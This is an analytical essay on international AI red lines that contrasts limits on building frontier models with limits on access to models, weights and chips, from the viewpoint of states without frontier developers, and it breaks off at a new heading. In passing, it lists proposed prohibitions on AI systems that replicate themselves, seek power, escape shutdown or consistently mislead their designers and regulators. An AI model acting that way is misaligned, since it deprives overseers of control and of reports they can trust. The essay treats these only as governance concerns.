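# Development-side and diffusion-side AI red lines, and what states without frontier developers want from each

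## Limits on building AI and limits on access to it

An AI red line is a prohibition on an AI capability or use that its supporters consider too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Scientists have asked governments for international red lines since at least 2024, a broad campaign took up the demand in 2025, and in September 2026 a group of national leaders asked for something similar. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable AI systems. Other states have no such company to regulate, but they live with the consequences of what those companies build. If more of these states helped draw the red lines, would the lines become stricter, and about what?

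A government can restrict what AI companies build, and it can also restrict who gets the finished systems or the hardware for making them. A state with no leading AI company is exposed to the dangers of AI built elsewhere, but it also depends on others for most of the advanced AI it uses. It might therefore want tighter rules on building and looser rules on access, rather than stricter rules overall.

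Both concerns appear in the leaders' appeal of September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among its signatories the heads of government of Norway, Germany, Canada and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates. They want mandatory testing of models before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that would convene states when models cross certain levels of capability. They want all this done "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported support from 21 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China and India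 are not on the published list.

### What there is to restrict

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. The developer runs large amounts of text and other data through it, and the training software repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Those numbers are the model's weights, which CFG's *Beyond the binary* describes as capturing what the model has learned. The weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or retrain it, for instance so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet.

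A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. Training them takes very large numbers of specialised chips. A company or government that doesn't own these chips can rent time on someone else's through cloud computing. A user in Nairobi, for example, could get access to advanced AI by paying for a model that runs on the developer's machines, downloading open weights, buying chips, or renting them. A government with authority over the supplier can close any of these routes separately.

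Many rules apply only above a threshold of capability or of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares two compute thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 reserves the term "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers may exceed either threshold, but doing so brings duties. One practical advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas measuring capability requires testing the model.

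### Sorting the rules

A building limit, or "development-side" red line, is a rule on which AI systems a developer may train or must prove safe. An access limit, or "diffusion-side" red line, is a rule on who may obtain or use models, weights, chips or cloud computing. "Development" here means building AI, not economic development.

Under a limit on building AI, permission usually depends on the system. If a model fails a mandatory test, neither a bank in Frankfurt nor a ministry in Nairobi can buy it. Permission under an access limit usually depends on the recipient, so the bank may get its chips while the ministry waits for a licence. The standard instrument for limiting access is export controls, which are laws that require a licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign persons or places.

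| Type of rule | What it restricts | Who feels it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | The size of a training run | Frontier developers | Building limit |
| Banned capability | Training or releasing a model that can do a named thing, such as copy itself without approval | Frontier developers | Building limit |
| Mandatory test before release | Release of a model that has not passed | Frontier developers, then all customers equally | Building limit |
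| Chip licence | Sale of advanced chips to certain countries or buyers | Those buyers | Access limit |
| Export control on weights | Transfer of a model's weights abroad | Foreign companies, laboratories and governments | Access limit |
| Blocking users by country | Use of an online model from certain places | People in those places | Access limit |
| Ban on publishing weights | Public download of a model | The developer in law, would-be downloaders in practice | Mixed |
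| Chip tracking | Holding chips without disclosing their location or use | Chip owners | Access limit in form, building limit in purpose |
| Ban on social scoring | Ranking people by their behaviour with AI | Authorities and companies that use AI | Limit on use |

Companies, as well as governments, can limit access to AI. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that on 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced it was restricting public access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic had already finished building it, so the decision limited only who could use it.

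Frontier developers, as well as states without any, have asked for limits on building AI. Røise (2026), in *Ber amerikanske myndigheter bremse utviklingen*, reported on 1 December 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the US government, in separate open letters, to set clear limits on how capable AI systems may become. Companies would have to document adequate safety before passing specified levels of capability. Both firms had already paused or postponed training of their most advanced models, and OpenAI's founders wrote that the pause had hurt them competitively. A common standard would spare cautious companies that disadvantage. If the US government agreed, it could set quite strict building limits without help from other states, which makes it harder to say what those states would add.

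### Cases that resist sorting

A law against publishing the weights of models above some level of capability is in effect a limit on access, although it binds the developer and depends on a property of the model, as a limit on building would. The developer may still train the model, use it and sell access to it online, but no one else can hold a copy.

How much a ban on publishing model weights would hurt states without frontier developers depends on how good open-weight models are. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated in November 2025 that they lagged less than a year behind the leading closed models, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the time they take to catch up at only a few months. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not need anyone's continuing permission. After a ban, it could subscribe to an online service instead, but only for as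 long as the vendor and the vendor's government allowed it. The ministry would therefore lose more than an American user, who could switch to another domestic supplier.

Supporters of a ban on releasing model weights reasonably argue that nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a dangerous model must be stopped before release, just as if it had failed a safety test. The ban might be wise for that reason, but it would still take access away from the same people. This effect on access is the better predictor of the position of a state without a frontier developer, because the state has no frontier company for the ban to bind. Such a state might still support the ban, since criminals can download public weights as easily as its ministries can.

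Chip tracking could help verify a cap on the size of training runs. If states agree to such a cap, someone has to check that no developer is carrying out a larger run in an undeclared data centre. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), by Chinese and Western scientists who meet as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), lists mechanisms built into AI chips as a possible means of verification, alongside independent audits and software audit trails. A chip might report its location or record the computation it has performed, and an inspector could compare the records with what the developer declared.

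The purpose there is to police the building of AI. But location reports would be just as useful to an exporting government that wanted to know which buyers had moved chips across a border, and a chip that can report on its owner could perhaps also be designed to stop working for that owner. Because the engineering could be identical in the two cases, an importing state would have to judge the arrangement by who receives the reports and what the recipients may do with them.

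By the time a model undergoes a mandatory pre-release test, it already exists, and the developer can use it internally whatever the result. The scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Venice suggested that, for models above an early-warning threshold, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case "prior to further training or deployment". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. Requiring approval before further training would limit development itself, while a test that governs only release mostly limits customers' access.

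### Limits on use

A ban on social scoring forbids one use of AI but leaves developers free to build the model and customers free to obtain it, so it belongs in neither group. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* distinguishes limits on use from limits on the behaviour of AI systems by the timing of enforcement. Limits on use resemble other rules on human conduct, so the authorities typically punish violations afterwards. Limits on system behaviour can also work beforehand, through design requirements, licences and certification.

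Limits on the same subject can be either building limits or access limits. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, which applies to whoever deploys the system. It also gives the example of a requirement that AI systems be unable to conduct public surveillance, even if a user instructs them to. This requirement is a building limit because it applies to the system's design, and the developer carries the burden of proof.

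Schwab and colleagues divide red lines more finely, into prohibitions on capabilities, uses and outcomes. A capability prohibition limits what a system can do and requires testing in advance. A use prohibition bars an application and requires enforcement against conduct. An outcome prohibition bars a harmful result, whatever anyone intended, and requires incident reports and liability. Only the capability prohibition is a limit on building AI in the sense used here.

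Limits on use need separate treatment when asking what states want, because any parliament can outlaw social scoring at home without having influence over a company in California. A government may also be keen to restrict foreign developers but much less keen to restrict its own police, so its record on use limits is poor evidence of what it would want from limits on building AI or on access to it.

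### What the main appeals ask for

The best-known public demand is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. More than 300 prominent individuals support it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. That now looks very unlikely. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

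The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* endorses no particular list of prohibitions but gives ten examples, six under "uses" and four under "behaviours". Most of the uses are simply applications, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, social scoring and undisclosed impersonation of humans. The suggested line on persuasion also depends on capability, because it would prohibit deploying systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations.

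The four behaviours lean towards building limits, with different points of attack:

- **Loss of control.** Developers could not build systems that people are unable to shut down immediately once they lose meaningful control.
- **Self-replication.** The ban would cover both developing and deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.
- **Weapons of mass destruction.** Here the wording covers only the deployment of systems that help to develop such weapons.
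- **Cyberattack.** The suggested line is against the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.

That last phrase comes closest to an access limit, because it allows controlled release to selected users without specifying who selects them. None of the ten examples concerns chips, cloud computing or a user's nationality, so a diplomat could accept the whole list and still take either side in a dispute over export licences.

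The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in October 2023, divide their demands more evenly between limits on building AI and limits on access to it. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in Beijing in March 2024, lists five things that AI systems should not do: replicate or improve themselves without human approval, seek power unduly, substantially help to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously, or consistently mislead their designers and regulators about any of this. It places the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross these lines, and says governments should register models and training runs above certain thresholds. These first demands are limits on building AI, or preparations for such limits.

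Under the Beijing text, registration should also give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", and a country's access to global markets should depend on whether an international audit finds that its regulations meet the common standard. The IDAIS signatories propose multilateral institutions to keep the most dangerous technologies from spreading while letting people everywhere share in AI's benefits. They do not say how to distinguish the dangerous technologies from the beneficial ones. This gap matters for general-purpose models, because the same model that helps a hospital write software may help an attacker break into that software.

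By 2026 the group had made the spread of capabilities a leading concern. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected non-state actors with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They prioritized protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on frontier models and improving evaluation. These priorities do not necessarily amount to a call for export controls, and they partly place demands on AI developers.

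### States without a frontier developer

A non-developing state is one that hosts no frontier developer, whether it is rich or poor. A developing country, in the UN's usage, is a lower- or middle-income state. Most developing countries are non-developing states, but China is an exception because it hosts frontier developers. Germany is a non-developing state but not a developing country.

Schwab and colleagues classify a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if, according to published third-party estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies' models below the threshold.

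The test relies on estimates and measures compute, although capability is what matters. A fixed threshold will also mean less as the frontier advances. The headquarters rule oddly leaves the United Kingdom in the sample even though Google DeepMind works from London, presumably because its parent company is American. If the threshold were the EU's 10²⁵, a single French or Canadian model between that figure and the current threshold would move its home country into the other class. France's ambition may matter more than its classification, because a government that hopes its national champion will reach the frontier already has a reason to think like a frontier state.

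Schwab and colleagues call a jurisdiction an "AI middle-power" only if it also has some international weight, through a large market, regional influence or active regulation. The term "non-developing state" has no such condition, so it covers Barbados as well as Japan. Germany, India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates meet both definitions but have little else in common.

Germany is rich and, as a member of the European Union, already applies the AI Act's duties on model providers. As an ally of the United States, it may worry less about being refused a chip licence than about depending on American suppliers in general. The Emirates can pay for advanced chips in quantity, so they need to bargain for the seller's permission. India has a large software industry and could hope to train frontier models itself one day. If it did, a low cap on training compute would restrict India as well as the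 United States, which the cap would already affect today. Kenya has the lowest composite score of the twenty jurisdictions on an index that Schwab and colleagues built from economic weight, computing infrastructure and four other factors. Removing a licence requirement would help Kenya little if no one in the country can afford the chips.

This last case shows that states asking for "access" may want permission, which looser access limits would grant, or supply, which takes money and hardware. Participants at the Barbados summit asked for supply. Xinhua reported a proposal for shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs, to give countries a basic level of computing power. A frontier state could fund such a pool without loosening its export controls.

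Three of the four states agreed on common wording, at least about testing. Germany, Kenya and the Emirates signed the September 2026 call. India did not, but the President of the Republic of Finland kept the call open to further leaders, and a missing signature is weak evidence of opposition.

### The divergence hypothesis and its rivals

The divergence hypothesis is that states without frontier developers, given more influence over AI red lines, would tighten limits on building AI and loosen limits on access to it. The natural baseline for both changes is the set of rules that the United States and China would adopt without those states' influence. Nobody can observe that baseline directly, and it is shifting, as the developers' letters to Washington illustrate. A state's request for mandatory testing supports the hypothesis only if the United States and China would otherwise have adopted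 a weaker requirement.

A country that leads in AI and wants to keep its lead might favor the opposite combination, with looser limits on building AI and tighter limits on access to it. For states without a frontier developer, three other alternatives are more plausible.

States without frontier developers might want tighter limits on both building AI and access to it. A government with a small cybersecurity staff has good reason to fear that a criminal gang will use a cheap, downloadable model, and could accept worse access for itself to keep such models scarce. Support from these states for bans on publishing model weights, or for controls on exports to third countries, would be evidence for this possibility.

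States without frontier developers might want looser limits on both building AI and access to it. Limits on building could delay better models, raise their price, or shut out latecomers who hope to train their own. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports on consultations held before a 2026 meeting on AI governance, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is weak evidence that states without frontier developers want looser limits, because the ranking does not separate them from governments that host such developers, and a minister who puts capacity first may still want dangerous models tested.

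Alternatively, states without frontier developers may share no common pattern, since they can want quite different remedies for that lack. If alliances, income and industrial ambition explain a government's position better than the absence of a developer does, the effect of including more states in negotiations would depend on which states joined. For example, adding twenty states like Germany could move a draft treaty in the opposite direction from adding twenty like India.

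## What theory predicts about the interests of states without a frontier developer

The first argument for the divergence hypothesis is that states without a frontier developer share the risks of frontier work but gain little from it directly, because most of the profit, tax revenue and military advantage goes to the developer's home country. They therefore give up little if that work slows down.

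*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between two superpowers to build superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant tasks. Each government can race or pause. The paper treats loss of control as a harm shared by the developer's country and its rival, and assumes that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. Third countries don't appear in the model, but a rough calculation with the same 15% shows how they could agree with a superpower about the danger and still disagree about whether to race. Rivalry aside, a government certain of winning the prize should take the gamble unless the catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as the prize is good. A government that expects only a tenth of the prize, through trade or cheaper medicines, should refuse once the catastrophe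 is more than about 0.57 times as bad as the full prize is good.

States without a developer stand to lose more when access is restricted. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* counts every country without a domestic AI champion as vulnerable, which means practically everyone except the United States and China. Losing online access to leading models would slow translation, software engineering, data analysis and drug development all at once. Online access is also the easiest kind to cut off, because a company can close an account at any time, whereas a chip that has crossed a border can't be recalled. Companies also tend to over-comply with export rules, so they may turn away customers they could legally serve.

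### An illustrative model

A small model makes these assumptions easier to test. Its numbers are invented and come from no data. Let *d* be the strictness of limits on building AI and *a* the strictness of limits on access, each running from 0 (no limit) to 1 (the strictest possible). A state's loss is

*D*(1 − *d*)² + *A*(1 − *a*)² + *pd* + *ba*

*D* is the weight the state gives to risks from what frontier developers build, and *A* is the weight it gives to risks from the spread of models and chips. *p* is the harm to the state from slower frontier work, and *b* is the harm from lost access. Because of the squared terms, each further restriction removes less risk than the one before, while the harms rise at a steady rate.

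A state prefers the level of strictness at which the benefit of slightly more restriction equals the loss it causes. For limits on building, that means −2*D*(1 − *d*) + *p* = 0, which gives *d\** = 1 − *p*/(2*D*). For limits on access, the same condition gives *a\** = 1 − *b*/(2*A*). If either value is below zero, the state wants no limit of that kind.

Suppose all states weigh the risks identically, with *D* = 10 and *A* = 4. A developer's home state loses a lot from slower frontier work but only some export sales from access limits. With *p* = 16 and *b* = 2, it prefers *d* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.75. A non-developing state with *p* = 4 and *b* = 6.4 prefers *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.2. They disagree only because their costs differ. More generally, the divergence hypothesis holds in this model if the non-developing state has a smaller *p* relative to *D*, and a larger *b* relative to *A*, than the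 home state does.

If the non-developing state could replace the home state's preferred rules with its own, its loss would fall from 12.25 to 7.44, and about three quarters of that gain would come from tighter building limits. Its diplomats might still spend most of their time on access, because a chip licence benefits the state that negotiated it, whereas a safer frontier protects every country, including those that did nothing to bring it about. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting free-rider problem, in which each country underinvests in safety because it can benefit from what others do.

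A small state may also think the effort is hopeless. Schwab and colleagues report Leicht's view that domestic regulation by such states could never do much to constrain frontier development and is now counterproductive. This argument is about what these states can achieve, so it doesn't settle the hypothesis, which is about what they would choose if they had more influence.

### When the prediction reverses

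The table below starts from the non-developing state's values and changes one or two of them at a time.

| Case | What changes | Preferred *d* | Preferred *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's home state, for comparison | *p* = 16, *b* = 2 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Non-developing state | Nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Government that thinks little of frontier risk | *D* = 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| State that fears armed groups and hackers | *A* = 16 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
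| State that plans its own frontier models | *p* = 18 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| State that rents out data centres | *p* = 12, *b* = 7.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| State too poor to use what it may buy | *b* = 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, the state wants looser building limits than the home state does if *p* rises above 16 or *D* falls below 2.5. It wants tighter access limits than the home state does if *A* rises above 12.8 or *b* falls below 2. These are three- to fourfold changes, but their size depends on the invented starting values, so it doesn't show that the hypothesis is robust. The direction of each change is more useful, because it can be compared with what is known about real countries.

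### The cost of slower frontier work

A low *p* looks especially doubtful for poor countries. Better models could bring new drugs or better teaching software, and a delay might hurt most where doctors and teachers are scarce. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety requirements should not unduly constrain AI's role in reducing poverty. But when the two states weigh the risk equally, the prediction reverses only if the non-developing state would lose more from a slowdown than the developer's own country would.

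A limit on training new frontier models seems unlikely to disrupt the uses of AI that matter most to poor governments today. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists these as early warnings for farmers, public health, access to education and digital identity. Existing models can do much of this work, and the limit would leave them in service. Countries that rely on open-weight models would also feel a slowdown later, because those models trail the frontier.

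For some countries *p* may even be negative, so they would gain from a slowdown. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) is about systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable tasks. The paper's Global South has more than 130 countries and excludes China and Singapore. Many of these countries have grown by exporting the products of cheap labour. Companies in rich countries could bring offshored IT services and telemarketing home and automate them, and later do the same with factory work as robots improve. Most of the productivity gains would go to the countries that develop the models or have the infrastructure and skills to use them.

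This is a good reason to doubt that faster frontier progress helps everyone, but a weaker reason to cap training. Companies can already automate much call-centre work with today's models, so a cap would protect only the jobs those models can't do.

The home state's *p* can also change, since much of it is fear that a rival will get ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two nearly equal rivals race if they think the catastrophe would be mild enough, but a mutual pause is stable if they think it would be bad enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows that the threat of a future race can give leading developers a reason to slow down now. It also reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower capabilities development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of other American AI firms soon supported him. If its *p* fell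 from 16 to 4, the home state would also choose *d* = 0.8, and states without a developer would have nothing to add on building limits, though they would still disagree about access.

### How seriously governments take the risk

*D* depends partly on what governments believe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that signatories would regard AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s, and would hold similar beliefs about its economic benefits. This assumption is defensible for governments that have already chosen to negotiate, but it would be a poor guide to the views of a finance ministry that has never had a reason to think about losing control of a superintelligence.

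Cai and Guan argue that for many Global South countries, the catastrophic risks of frontier models are not among their most pressing concerns. In their view, countries that put development first don't deny these risks but resist narrowing AI governance to frontier safety and expensive compliance. A Brookings essay on open-access AI and safety research in Africa describes similar priorities. Most AI funding there appears to go to healthcare, agriculture and education, and the essay criticizes the lack of interest in AI safety.

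If *D* is below a quarter of the home state's weight, the building half of the hypothesis fails. But a state can give something low priority without giving it low weight, and tests of American models cost a health minister in a poor country nothing. The worry about compliance costs, too, mostly concerns rules that a poor country would have to apply to its own start-ups. Cai and Guan infer priorities from national strategies, budgets and partnerships, which seldom cover what a government would like to forbid developers in California from doing.

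Abungu and colleagues think that governments in the Global South ought to have a high *D*, whatever they believe now, because developers have no reliable way to ensure that their most capable systems pursue the goals people intend, and the result could be mass death or even human extinction. National rules would offer little protection. Users could get around a block on a foreign model with a virtual private network, which hides their location, and the data centres that run the model may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society by late 2024. They therefore advise these countries to form coalitions and press leading companies and Western governments while the systems are still under development. They don't propose particular limits, but their reasoning favours controls on development, which a state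 without a frontier developer can't impose alone.

### The danger of spread

The same work contains the strongest argument for strict access limits. Abungu and colleagues expect highly capable AI to make wars deadlier, and Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Armed groups without their own data centres could adapt commercial products, buy from smugglers or find a foreign patron. Abungu and colleagues cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supplied drones and weapons to the warring sides in Sudan. AI could also automate the search for software flaws and attack many systems at once, which would be especially dangerous for a state with few security specialists.

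All this raises *A*. But weak defences raise *b* too, because a government that can't hire enough specialists may need AI to find the flaws in its own systems. The formula depends only on the ratio of *b* to *A*, so if both triple, the state's preferred access limit stays at 0.2. Whether weak cyber defences are a reason for strict limits depends on whether the government expects to be better at using the technology to defend itself than its enemies are at using it to attack.

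A single number for access also combines the state's own access with everyone else's. The loss *b* comes from limits on the state's own ministries and companies, while most of the risk *A* comes from others' access. A government fighting an insurgency would want strict limits on the rebels' access and none on its own, and each of its neighbours would likewise want strict limits on others but none on itself.

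Rulers and citizens may disagree as well. Abungu and colleagues fear that repressive governments will use AI agents to watch and threaten dissidents in countries where the courts and regulators are too weak to stop them. That gives dissidents a reason to keep such tools scarce. But officials negotiate the treaties, and those who want the tools would count them among the things they lose if they lose access.

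Another security argument applies to more than the countries with weak defences. *Silicon Borders* reports the view that a United States with a lead of a few years can develop AI more carefully, so export controls might make everyone safer, including the people they exclude. The Cairo Review article questions this, partly because the controls encourage China to develop its own chips. A non-developing state that accepted the argument would have a higher *A* and might tolerate worse access.

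### India, the Gulf and the poorest states

Cai and Guan sort the Global South into four types by capability and priorities. Most members of the African Union put development first. Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) try to balance outside rules with flexible guidelines of their own. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want industries and rules that they control. Small island states mostly adopt rules written elsewhere. Infrastructure varies widely, from 296 data centres in India to 28 in Nigeria and three in Rwanda, by Cai and Guan's count.

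India's ambition to build its own models raises *p*. At *p* = 18, the state in the example wants almost no limits of either kind. But the form of the rule also matters. Requiring an expensive safety case for every new model hurts a newcomer with little money more than an established company. A cap on the size of training runs could help India for a while by holding the leaders in place while it caught up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), knowledge that spreads from the leader closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. If that fraction were 5% and the leader stood still, the gap would halve in a little over a year. India could rationally support a cap now and oppose it once an Indian company reached it.

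The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have 57 and 60 data centres on the same count, and Cai and Guan describe them as hubs that run on capital. If foreign developers rent these centres for training, the host loses some business under a building limit, so *p* goes up. The host also needs a steady supply of imported chips, so *b* goes up too. In the table, the host's preferred building limit is therefore 0.4, still well above the home state's, and its preferred access limit is close to zero. But a Gulf government may only want an exemption. Once it has its own licence, it can profit from customers in neighbouring states that have none, and it has much less interest in looser rules for everybody.

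The legal limits may hardly matter for the poorest states. The Brookings essay reports that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, cost the equivalent of 22% of GDP per person in South Africa, 69% in Senegal and 75% in Kenya. In a study of data scientists who use the African platform Zindi, 1% had such chips on site and 4% paid for cloud access to them. The rest worked on ordinary laptops or with free online tools. Only about half the people in Sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022. So *b* is small for chips, but it may be much larger for online services and downloadable models, which these users can get.

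Even those routes depend on the goodwill of suppliers. The essay cites an African alignment researcher who met with scepticism when he asked developers for access to their models, though it quotes no government. It suggests that African countries should negotiate for access in multilateral AI agreements, and that their researchers should offer something useful in return, such as tests in languages other than English, where dangerous behaviour may go unnoticed. This kind of access makes AI models safer, a benefit the simple model can't represent because in it more access always means more risk.

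Because of these differences, Cai and Guan doubt that the Global South will become a third pole in AI governance soon. They expect loose cooperation on affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. These all concern access or supply, and none limits what anyone builds. If they are right, these states will agree more easily on the access half of the divergence hypothesis than on the half about building. Their report appeared for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference, and its conclusion suits China, which offers poorer countries infrastructure and open models. But much of the evidence on poverty and infrastructure comes from elsewhere and supports the same conclusion.

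### Which states have to cooperate

Global public goods benefit every country, whether or not it contributed to them. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classifies these goods by whose effort determines their supply. Two of his types are relevant here: mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do, and weakest links, which depend on the states that contribute the least.

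A building limit works if the states that could host frontier training, for now chiefly the United States and China, hold back. States without a frontier developer, such as Kenya, are already doing so. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) treats restraint between two countries as a prisoners' dilemma, in which both do better if both hold back, but each would most like the other to do so alone. Two countries can solve this with a treaty under which each complies only as long as the other does. In larger groups, the threat to stop complying loses credibility, because members who abandon their own restraint to punish a cheat also harm themselves. So a building limit may be easier to keep among two states than among fifty, and it does not need the non-developing states to work.

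The number of actors able to do frontier work may not stay small. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that if systems able to assist AI research spread, more actors can do this work and a coordinated pause becomes harder. A state that wants strict limits on building therefore has some reason to accept limits on access, though how much the building limits rely on the access limits depends on enforcement.

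Guarding a model's weights is closer to a weakest-link good. If twenty countries hold copies and nineteen guard theirs well, a leak from the twentieth can still make the model available worldwide. Chips are different because a smuggler who gets a thousand out of a country has supplied only a thousand. Each country's enforcement therefore adds to the total, as each country's cuts do with greenhouse gases. AI Impacts (2016), which applied Barrett's scheme to superintelligence, reproduces a table that lists nuclear non-proliferation under mutual restraint but the securing of nuclear materials under weakest links. Similarly, doing without a dangerous AI model is a form of mutual restraint, while storing one safely is a weakest-link problem. Safe storage requires cooperation from every state that holds weights or chips, including states that will never train a frontier model.

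Weakest links can fail for lack of money even when everyone stands to gain. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world an estimated $1.35 billion a year, yet it nearly failed. Poor countries where the disease was endemic paid two thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. According to the Brookings essay, Africa is ill-equipped to enforce safeguards against advanced AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so African states might not be able to keep a promise to guard frontier weights without outside help.

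The comparison with smallpox is too hopeful in one respect, because the last country willing to host unrestricted models would have the whole market and therefore a reason to keep hosting them. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, since its own effort would end the disease and the need to vaccinate.

It is also debatable whether an access limit is a public good. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, accuses Barrett of stretching the idea to cases such as cloning bans, where people disagree about whether the outcome is good. He argues that the framework is appealing because it concerns outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. Export controls that keep chips from Kenya but not from Germany don't fit that description very well. They look more like the rules of a club, whose members share benefits that outsiders lack, and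 a government outside the club has little reason to help enforce them.

Barrett proposes payment as a way to get countries with unlike interests to cooperate. The 1990 amendments to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, compensated developing countries for the agreed extra costs of complying, while states that stayed out faced trade restrictions. In a comparable bargain on AI, states without a frontier developer could offer to guard weights and stop chip smuggling on their own territory in return for assured access and limits on development that they can't impose themselves. The offer would be worth more from the Emirates than from Rwanda. A supplier can also avoid the bargain by refusing to ship chips or weights, which leaves the state with nothing to guard.

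## Why strictness may not be one quantity

If states without a frontier developer struck such a bargain, limits on development would tighten and limits on their access would loosen. The resulting rules might not be clearly stricter or more lenient overall than the ones the United States and China would have written alone.

One package of rules is plainly stricter than another if it is at least as strict on every dimension and stricter on at least one. This ranking is called a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked. In the illustrative model, *d* was the strictness of limits on building AI and *a* the strictness of limits on access, each from 0 to 1. A package at (0.5, 0.5) is plainly stricter than one at (0.3, 0.4) and plainly looser than one at (0.5, 0.9).

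In that model, neither of the two main positions is plainly stricter than the other. The developer's home state preferred (0.2, 0.75) and the state without a developer preferred (0.8, 0.2), because the same limits burden them to different degrees. The second position is 0.6 higher on building and 0.55 lower on access.

Treaties are harder to rank by strictness when they have more dimensions, and real treaties have many. Even *d* combines compute caps, banned capabilities and mandatory tests, which a treaty could tighten separately. For two random packages with independent dimensions, the chance that one is stricter on every dimension is one in two with two dimensions, but only one in sixteen with five.

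### The weight inside an index

A diplomat who wants a single score anyway could take a weighted average,

*S* = *w*·*d* + (1 − *w*)·*a*

where *w* is the importance of building limits, between 0 and 1. The developers' package then scores 0.75 − 0.55*w* and the newcomers' package scores 0.2 + 0.6*w*. The scores are equal when 1.15*w* = 0.55, so the ranking flips at *w* = 0.478.

If wider participation moved the rules from the developers' package to the newcomers' package, whether it tightened them depends on *w*. At *w* = 0.4 the strictness score falls from 0.53 to 0.44, but at *w* = 0.6 it rises from 0.42 to 0.56. The parties have good reason to dispute *w*, because an official who regards export controls as a serious safety measure will want a low value, and one who regards them as a trade barrier will want a high one.

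Even with equal weights, which look like a fair compromise, the ranking depends on how the analyst drew the scales. People may agree that 0 means no limit and 1 means the strictest possible limit but disagree about what counts as halfway. Replacing *d* with its square root would keep both ends of the scale and the order of the building limits. At *w* = 0.5, however, the newcomers' package leads by 0.50 to 0.475 on the original scale, and the developers' package leads by 0.60 to 0.55 on the new one.

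Governments can agree on which package is stricter without agreeing on the exact weight. If one sets *w* at 0.55 and another at 0.9, they disagree widely about how much access controls matter, but both would call the newcomers' package stricter.

### The same problem in environmental policy

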